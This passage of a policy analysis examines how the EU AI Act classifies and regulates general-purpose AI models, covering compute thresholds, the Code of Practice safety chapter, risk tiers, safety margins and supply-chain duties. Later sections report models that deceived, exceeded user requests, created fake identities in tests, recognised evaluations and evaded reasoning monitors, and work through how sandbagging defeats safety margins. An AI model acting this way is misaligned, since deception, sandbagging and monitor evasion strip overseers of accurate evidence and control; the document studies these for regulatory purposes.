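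The compute threshold spares most small firms because reaching it is expensive. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can spend that much on one model can presumably afford to estimate its compute and write to the Commission. This argument weakens as chips improve, because the same number of operations costs less and smaller firms can reach the threshold.

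The ability to check compute is also limited. Erben and colleagues discuss checking it by comparing estimates from hardware and from model design, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. But they note that only DeepSeek, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, had shared details of its training methods and use of compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

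### What compute misses

The most general objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI's figures illustrate this, although it produced them for another purpose. It estimates the compute of models whose makers disclose little by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It also tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. The model was below the EU threshold but performed like a typical model above it. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model with more than four times its compute. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and benchmark scores cover only some of what a regulator cares about. Even so, a threshold that treats all operations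 as equal will misclassify some unusually efficient models.

Distillation makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including this text, takes another 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. As with the 10^23 test, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B does not count toward the total.

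One practical argument for this exclusion is that a small company often cannot know how much compute went into a model it only rents. Another is that if the larger model's compute counted in full, almost every small model that learned from a leading one would also exceed the threshold, however little it had learned. But with the exclusion, the Commission needs another way to notice a distilled model with dangerous abilities, and for now that means designation.

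Reinforcement learning is harder to assess because it may improve a model much more than the same amount of pre-training. The model attempts problems, its answers are scored, and training adjusts its parameters to make good answers more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and this computation should count under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 generated a trillion tokens of attempts and then trained on all of them. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it, this would add about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the original total. Yet a run of that size could greatly improve the model's mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, began as a version of DeepSeek-V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI thinks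 o1's training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

Computation at run time does not count toward a training threshold, because it takes place after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training thresholds lose much of their value if developers can improve a model's answers by using more computation at run time. DeepSeek-V3.2's wins over Gemini 3, described earlier, are an example. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores, because some of the models' performance comes from computation at run time.

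Erben and colleagues accept most of this. They write that pre-training compute has become less correlated with capability, citing run-time computation, synthetic data and training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. They also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. But they still regard compute as the best available pre-release measure of what a model may be able to do, because other measures do worse on the properties a regulator needs.

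Their main proposal is to use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to decide whether a model has reached a particular level of danger. They would also count all computation that directly updates the parameters of a released model, allow exceptions only under clear criteria, and review the threshold regularly.

This reply works well against the objection about better algorithms. If every leading developer learns to train more efficiently, the models trained with the most compute will probably still be among the most capable, even though the same amount of compute produces a more capable model than before. The reply works less well against distillation and run-time computation, because these can bring a model near the frontier with far less training compute than its competitors used. A list of the 20 largest training runs could therefore omit some of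 the 20 most capable models. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a low figure is poor evidence that the remaining models are safe.

### A moving frontier and a fixed number

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which change every few months, but the compute threshold for presuming that a model has them has stayed the same since the Act became law in 2024. The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission will consider whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, including how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a much better chance than one at 5 × 10^26, but it still has to notify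 the Commission, make its case and carry out the extra duties while it waits for a decision.

The European Commission tells providers on its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* to notify it when they know that they are developing "one of the most advanced models", as if the trigger no longer depended only on compute. But the only current triggers for notification under the guidelines are based on compute, including one for firms that modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider with a very efficient model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might conclude from the Commission's page that it has to notify, and from the guidelines that it does not.

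The mismatch affects older models too. A provider that notifies because of compute has to submit any objections with the notification. If its model is at the frontier then, the objections will probably fail. A few years later, the same model may be far behind. Article 52 lets a provider request reassessment if the Commission designated its model under the Annex XIII criteria, but not if the model was classified through the compute presumption. That provider could argue that its model no longer fits the definition, but the Act sets out no procedure for this.

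Whether a fixed compute threshold should rise or fall over time also depends on whether lawmakers want to regulate a given level of ability or only the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match GPT-4 with 7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, already below the 10^25 threshold, and with less than 10^24 after three. The threshold should therefore fall if lawmakers worry about what GPT-4 could do. But the largest training runs also keep growing, so more and more models exceed 10^25 FLOP without being near the frontier, and the threshold should rise if lawmakers want to watch only the leaders.

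The Act's wording leaves some room for both. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because the same capability needs less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more firms can afford large training runs. The phrase "state of the art", read with the definition of high-impact capabilities, favours a threshold that moves with the most advanced models.

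The Act's definition mostly reserves the strictest duties for the leading models, without justifying that choice. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because newer models are better at chemistry. Defences may improve, and regulators may understand an old model well enough to stop watching it closely, but neither follows from its place in a ranking. Evidence can show what a model of a given size can do, but it is a political choice whether to apply the strictest duties to the leading models or to every model above some level of danger.

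### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, counting variants of the same model once. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher. Only nine of the 33 compute estimates are in Epoch's high-precision category, while 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models also reach the threshold.

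Forecasters expect the number of models above regulatory compute thresholds to grow rapidly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The same problem arises a little later for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Projecting from past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above it when 2027 begins and more than 200 three years later.

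Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Epoch's list includes two models from the French developer Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would remove both from the presumption.

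Dismissing the request for that reason would be unfair, because Erben and colleagues' aim of watching 10 to 20 models also implies a higher threshold. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered six of those 25 and anywhere from none to all of the other eight, for a total of six to 14. The threshold would now have to be higher still. Epoch's estimates are too rough for setting an exact threshold, but providers give the Commission more precise ones in their notifications.

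The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, through a delegated act, but has been slow to do so. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. Article 51 still contained the 10^25 figure as of 27 July. An undated Commission web page describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the Commission does not appear to have announced a new figure.

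A threshold could also move automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of covered models would then grow more slowly, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a competitor's secret training run might raise the threshold while its own was under way. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a figure each year and applying it to training runs that start afterwards.

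### Benchmarks, users and tiers

Benchmarks seem the obvious alternative because they test capabilities, which the Act's definition is based on. Article 51 already calls for "indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission can specify them in a delegated act. To help with this, the Joint Research Centre (2025) has published a collection of studies, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. But according to LexisNexis, the Commission gave its work on systemic-risk criteria lower priority in February.

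The main weakness of benchmarks is that a developer can run them only once it has a model to test. Forecasts based on smaller models can help, but they would be an unreliable basis for imposing duties on a model that does not yet exist. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right, so someone would have to keep replacing the tests. Scores depend partly on the software around the model, and a developer that wants a low score may not try hard to get a high one. Developers can also deliberately stay just under any published threshold, including one based on compute.

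Another criterion is the number of users, since even a minor flaw can do a lot of harm if millions of people rely on the model. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to reach, and Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This gives the Commission a reason to consider placing the model in the top tier, but does not place it there automatically. The user threshold helps identify widely used models that are not especially advanced, which a compute threshold would miss if they were small and efficient.

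The number of users is a poor trigger for duties meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. A model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous with ten users if one of them wants to design one. The number of users is also unknown before release, and nobody can reliably count them for a model that people download and run on their own computers. It is therefore a sensible additional trigger for harms that grow with use, such as manipulation or unfair treatment, but it should not replace a test of capability.

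Tiers would let regulators combine these measures instead of choosing one. The EU already has a simple version in its thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A more gradual scheme could use compute as an easy first check. Above one threshold, a developer would notify the regulator and run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine whether the strictest duties applied. A separate trigger based on the number of users or test results could cover small models below the compute threshold.

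The EU's procedure has most of the necessary parts but uses them in a different order. A model above 10^25 FLOP gets the full set of extra duties at once, and the European Commission weighs its actual capabilities only if the provider objects. Below the threshold, nobody has to look for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission suspects a model has them. Testing first would cost developers of ordinary large models less and make mistakes in the compute threshold less serious. But it would rely heavily on the quality of the tests, and the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

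## How duties should grow with capability

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the extra duties for models in the EU's top tier, but it does not specify how much testing is enough or how safe a model has to be before its provider can release it. The Code of Practice addresses both in its Safety and Security chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The chapter sets out a detailed procedure but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

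### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework. If the Paris firm in the earlier example notifies the Commission on 15 March, its last possible day, it must approve its framework within four weeks, by 12 April, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. While developing the model, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute. It must complete at least one full assessment cycle before release.

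The cycle begins with a list of risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The firm must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a power company's control software.

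The firm then defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For cyberattacks, the lowest tier might be a model that finds familiar flaws in small programs, the next a model that finds new flaws in widely used software, and the highest a model that attacks a well-defended network without human help. The firm must always include at least one tier that its model has not reached, so that it describes the next danger in advance. The framework also outlines the safeguards that each tier would require.

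Next, the firm's testers must get as much out of the model as a likely attacker could, and must use tools and surrounding software similar to those its customers will use. This partly addresses the concern that harnesses add capability after release, at least for harnesses the developer knows about. The firm then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

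Finally, the firm compares the results with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can proceed if they are. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers, and limiting access to vetted customers.

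By the time it releases the model, the firm must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. A firm acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately provides its main reasons for judging the risks acceptable. With some exceptions, it must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

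For each risk with tiers, the developer must also include in its framework a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The Paris firm might put the chance of reaching its second cyberattack tier at 30% within six months and 70% within a year. The AI Office would then know roughly when the safeguards for that tier need to be ready. The Code attaches no penalty to a wrong forecast, and a developer may prefer a late date because an early one prompts questions. But the developer's safety margin must reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a firm that has repeatedly misjudged its models should leave a wider margin.

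The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter probably has no practical effect on many of the 21, because the experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have models in the top tier.

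Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to comply with Article 55. According to GovAI's report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods these companies use, so Meta cannot expect the Commission to ignore the chapter. For signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

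### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the chapter divides the management of these risks into four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, concentrates on this measure because it finds the need for clarification greatest there. The chapter presumes that a developer complies if it assigns the responsibilities roughly as follows:

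| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the executives who own the risks, and checking their work | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
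| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research owns the risks because that person has the most control over the model. But the head of research usually also wants the model to succeed, so someone else has to monitor the work and a third person has to report on it to the board. If the Paris firm also made its head of product its chief risk officer, it would lose the presumption and have to show in some other way that its arrangement worked. Smaller firms can use simpler arrangements, such as a single board member instead of a committee.

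The chapter also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, but Measure 8.1 gives none of the four a veto over a release. A chief risk officer could have a large budget and direct access to the board and still lose the argument to the head of research. The Model Report must at least describe how the company decided to proceed. The Commission's report interprets the chapter's requirements by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns Measure 8.1 into a checklist.

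### Does more capability mean more risk?

The argument for making duties grow with capability has three premises: a more capable model can do more harm, this potential for harm makes the model riskier in practice, and extra duties reduce the risk enough to justify the burden they impose.

Greater capability clearly increases the potential for harm from deliberate misuse. A model that cannot find flaws in software is little use to a criminal who wants to exploit them. Mistakes are different, because a more capable model usually makes fewer of them.

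Suppose a billion people each ask a weak model one medical question a month. If one answer in ten million leads to serious harm, the model seriously harms 100 people a month, or 1,200 a year. A stronger model would probably harm fewer. The Code lists risk that grows with a model's reach among the features that can contribute to systemic risk. But like the Act's definition, it also requires a connection with high-impact capabilities. The Commission could try to designate the model because of its impact, but the provider would have a good argument that bad medical advice is not a risk "specific to" capabilities the model does not have.

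A trigger based on the number of users makes sense for this kind of harm. The duties could be limited to monitoring complaints and correcting common errors.

Strong safeguards raise a different difficulty. Imagine a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses 99.9% of requests to do so. Someone who asks once has one chance in a thousand of getting an answer. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks a thousand times has this chance of succeeding at least once:

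1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A developer that closes an account after three attempts reduces the chance to about 0.3%, unless the person can keep opening new accounts. Safeguards can therefore make a very capable model fairly safe, but only while they work, and a thief who steals the weights may be able to remove them. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. That seems right, because the duty to test the model and guard its weights should depend on what it can do, while the decision to release it should depend on the risk that remains after safeguards.

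The Code reflects a limited version of the argument that a model no stronger than its rivals adds no risk. It reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than a reference model on relevant tests and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. For example, such a model does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question. But the reference model must itself have gone through the full cycle, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication, and the developer must know it well. The Code treats this last condition as met for a developer's own models. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify, because an outsider cannot inspect its design and safeguards.

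This is stricter than comparing capabilities alone, with good reason. Two models can score the same on a chemistry test even though one refuses dangerous requests and the other answers them. A second model with weak safeguards also gives an attacker another place to try. The Code is more lenient about theft. Developers do not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one anybody can download. Comparing capabilities makes sense here because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

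There is little evidence that more duties mean less risk. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template for a safety framework based mainly on the Code's chapter, but wrote that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR also warned that the template might not fully comply with the rules, so its statement is not a judgement on the Code itself. Still, it suggests that a developer could produce a document with all the expected headings and remain almost as dangerous. Paperwork also takes time that safety staff could spend improving safeguards. Each extra duty therefore needs its own justification, such as a decision that a test result could change or an attack that a security measure could stop.

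### A tier at 50 and a score of 45

Tests can only estimate which tier a model belongs in. In a hypothetical example, a developer's second tier for cyberattack capability begins at a score of 50 out of 100. Its new model scores 45, plus or minus 8. That range, 37 to 53, includes the boundary, so the model could belong in either the first or second tier.

If the 8 points represent a 95% confidence interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error is 8 ÷ 1.96, or about 4.1 points. The boundary is 5 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above the score. With no other information about the model, the chance that its true score is 50 or more is about 11%.

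A safety margin changes which number the developer compares with 50:

| How the developer reads the result | Number to compare with 50 | In the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 45 | No |
| The score plus the statistical error | 45 + 8 = 53 | Yes |
| The same after a test with four times as many tasks | 45 + 4 = 49 | No |
| The longer test, plus 6 points in case attackers have better tools | 45 + 4 + 6 = 55 | Yes |

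Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it, assuming the score stays at 45. This gives the developer a useful incentive to test more thoroughly, because doing so reduces the margin. But a longer test cannot correct for testers who lacked a good harness, so the last row adds another six points. The Code requires developers to consider this problem, later improvements in the model, and the possibility that someone will get around the model's safeguards.

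Without a margin, if the score understates the model's capability, the developer releases a second-tier model with safeguards designed for the first tier, which puts the public at risk. A margin shifts the burden of error to the developer, which may pay for safeguards it did not need, and to customers, who may wait longer or find that the model refuses harmless requests.

The size of the margin should depend on how bad each mistake would be. With an 11% chance that the model is in the tier, extra safeguards are worthwhile on average if 0.11 × H is greater than 0.89 × C, where H is the harm they would prevent if the model is in the tier and C is their cost if it is not. H therefore has to be more than about eight times C, which is almost certainly true if the tier concerns attacks on power grids but may not be if it concerns break-ins to abandoned websites. The Code calls for a margin "appropriate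 for the systemic risk" but gives no number, so the developer largely decides how to divide the consequences of error between itself and everyone else.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The same is true of the tiers themselves. A signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate. It quotes the US standards agency NIST, which recommends that developers safely stop development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are present. A developer could agree with NIST and still set its thresholds so high that it never had to stop.

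Developers know their models better than any regulator, and a legal limit tied to one benchmark would soon be out of date. These are practical reasons for leaving the choice to developers. But knowledge that helps them estimate a risk does not entitle them to decide how much of it other people should bear, particularly when developers earn the revenue from a release and strangers may suffer the harm.

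Leaving it to developers also makes their decisions hard to compare. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they assess and report biological risks, and that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that the providers partly wrote. A company makes a judgement when it decides what "safe" means or when to stop testing, but it may present the result as a technical finding. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It would help the AI Office notice when one firm rates a risk "moderate" and another rates the same risk "high", but the firms would still decide which rating was acceptable.

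Some of this discretion was controversial from the start. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened the Code's provisions on risk assessment and public transparency.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of self-regulation. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model in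 two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions.

OpenAI's reasons concerned how the model tended to behave, not how capable it was. The Code requires developers to base risk tiers on capabilities and lets them add behavioral tendencies. Tiers based only on capability might have put GPT-6.1 Astra in the same tier as its predecessor, although Astra was more dangerous. Requiring tiers to account for both capabilities and tendencies would make sense for the risk of losing control of a model.

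Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company had the power to make that decision. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI lost a product just before its annual developer conference. A competitor in the same position might well have released the model. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough. The case supports part of this argument. OpenAI was willing to give up revenue for safety, which the most cynical critics would not have predicted, but nobody outside the company had set the safety standard or could have enforced it.

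A company can change the safety commitments it sets itself. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November cited the change as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

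Anthropic has signed the Code, which still commits it not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. But the Code lets a signatory revise its criteria if it explains the change to the AI Office and can justify the new version. The strictness of the commitment therefore depends on how willing the AI Office is to reject a poor justification.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a related clause. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

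Such a clause is reasonable when anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, because one company's refusal to provide it may then protect almost nobody. But if several companies have the same clause, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them, and each looser release could then justify the next. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The Code has no general exception of this kind. A signatory might still argue that the risks "stemming from the model" are small when a rival's model already creates the same ones. The AI Office should probably reject that argument unless the developer can show that its own release adds very little risk.

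Giving the decision to the state would not remove the difficulty. A government may want a powerful model for its own armed forces or hope that a national company wins, and officials who lack technical staff may approve whatever the developer proposes. A more promising arrangement would have public authorities decide how much risk is tolerable for a few very severe harms, such as a biological attack, and have developers propose how to measure that risk and keep it below the limit. Better evidence could help estimate how likely a model is to cause such a harm, but deciding what likelihood would make release unacceptable is a political choice, whoever makes it.

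### Models that can tell when they are being tested

Both arrangements depend on tests, and some models now show signs of recognising them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations where it could attack open-source software projects. Jackson reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often appeared aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

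OpenAI's next flagship release, GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. We can't tell from the test scores alone whether the model became better behaved or better at recognising when to behave well. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

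A model that recognises an evaluation can skew the results in either direction. It may hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging, or avoid conduct it would engage in elsewhere. It may also attack more freely because nobody appears to be at risk, and the test then overstates the danger. In tests of capability, the main concern is sandbagging, because a model cannot easily fake a solution to a problem it is unable to solve.

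Sandbagging would defeat the safety margin in the illustration. Suppose the model could really score 56 but deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it could solve. It would then score about 45 each time the developer tested it. A test with four times as many tasks would reduce the statistical error from 8 points to 4, making the developer more confident in a score that is too low.

The Code lists a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested as a possible source of risk, and it requires developers to use the best available methods to minimise deception during tests. They can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or test a version with few safeguards. They also have to show how far the test environment differs from real use, and monitor the model after release. A large difference between the model's behaviour in tests and with customers would be strong evidence that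 the tests were misleading, but it would only appear after customers had the model.

It would therefore be unwise to relax a developer's duties because of a reassuring test result alone, especially for the most capable models. A high score on a dangerous task is good evidence of ability and should trigger the safeguards for that tier. A low score needs support from other evidence, such as fine-tuning that fails to raise it, or general ability too low to make the dangerous task plausible. For behaviour such as deception, the developer should also have safeguards that would still work if the model acted worse with customers than in tests, such as limits on which accounts and computers it can reach. This would sometimes burden the developer of a harmless model with safeguards it doesn't need. Better methods for detecting sandbagging would reduce that burden, which gives developers a commercial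 reason to invest in them.

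## Who must do what along the supply chain

The hiring tool from Lyon shows that a company can have a legal duty it is unable to fulfil, while a company that could fix a fault may not know the fault exists. From December 2027 the start-up will have to check its tool for bias. It can rewrite the tool's instructions or switch models, but it cannot correct the data the model learned from, and it may not know that the model scores applicants lower for a gap in their CV. The developer in California could find that fault and remove it through further training, but it does not know that a hospital is using its model to choose nurses, and no rule requires it to ask.

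Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper funded by Microsoft, describe the same split across AI supply chains generally. They add that the firms adapting the models are closest to the harm but are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. A disclosure rule can help when a firm keeps what it knows confidential, but it helps much less when the firm has not noticed the risk it created, or when the risk appears only once several firms' parts work together.

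In the hiring example, knowledge, control and duties are spread like this:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can change | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, California | How it trained and tested the model | The original weights and safeguards | Article 53 documentation, since August 2025 |
| Cloud company | Which accounts use the model, and how much | Who has access | None for the model, if it is only a host |
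| Software firm, Munich | Which CVs and interview notes it added | The fine-tuned weights | None as a model provider; a written agreement with the start-up from December 2027 |
| Start-up, Lyon | What the tool is for and how it scores people | Instructions, scoring, choice of model | All the duties of a high-risk provider, from December 2027 |
| Hospital, Madrid | Its vacancies, and how its staff use the scores | Whether to rely on a score | The lighter duties of a deployer, from December 2027 |

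### What a model's provider owes product makers

Article 53 requires a model's provider to write two sets of documents, one for the authorities and one for product makers. According to the European Commission's FAQ on its guidelines, the first covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use. The second covers the model's intended tasks, the provider's acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, instructions for building the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider must offer the second set without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. A product maker that does not receive it can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint.

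The Lyon start-up would learn from these documents how to connect the model and roughly what data it was trained on. The documents are also supposed to explain the model's limitations, so a careful developer would include its test results. But the documents would mention CV gaps only if the developer had thought to test for them.

They would also describe the wrong model, because the start-up uses the Munich firm's fine-tuned version. The Munich firm changed the model too little to become a model provider, so it does not have to write Article 53 documents, and the Californian developer documents only its own model. As a result, nobody documents the training data that bears most directly on hiring.

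### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 covers AI systems that change hands or change purpose. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The last can happen without any engineering. If the Madrid hospital subscribed to a general office assistant and its personnel department instructed it to rank job applicants, the hospital would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the testing and paperwork that involves. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that these rules are particularly difficult to apply to general-purpose and agentic systems because it is harder to tell what they are for.

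The maker of the assistant then stops being the provider of that system, but it may have to help the hospital. Under the final text of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, this help must include supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. This list is fuller than the one for model documentation.

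The duty to help has a large exception: the original provider owes nothing if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most providers of general assistants already have a reason to say this, because the Commission's draft guidance would otherwise treat their systems as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service will not be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. So a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk category has to exclude those uses consistently, which also frees it from having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

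The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs. One defense is that the hospital was clearly warned and could have bought a tool made for recruitment. The exception also protects firms that never sought high-risk customers from being drawn into those customers' compliance, a possible effect of the Act that CERRE identifies. But it means that Article 25 mainly discourages improvised uses and does little to get information to the people who improvise anyway.

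The start-up in Lyon is better placed, because another paragraph of Article 25 deals with suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amended text names AI models, and this paragraph does not let suppliers opt out. It should therefore apply to the Munich firm, whose fine-tuning data Article 53 does not cover.

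The Act leaves the two sides to agree on what information is "necessary", and a start-up negotiating with a large developer will usually get the developer's standard terms. Gardhouse and her co-authors note that in the United States, software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks they had little practical control over.

The rule on written agreements also fits badly with open-source models. It exempts publishers of free and open-source tools and components, but not publishers of general-purpose models. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk does not have to write documentation for product makers. Yet read literally, the rule would require it to have a written agreement with every company that provides a high-risk system using the model, including companies it does not know about. A licence might count as such an agreement, although standard open-source licences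 do not oblige the model's provider to help.

### Developers that exclude Europe

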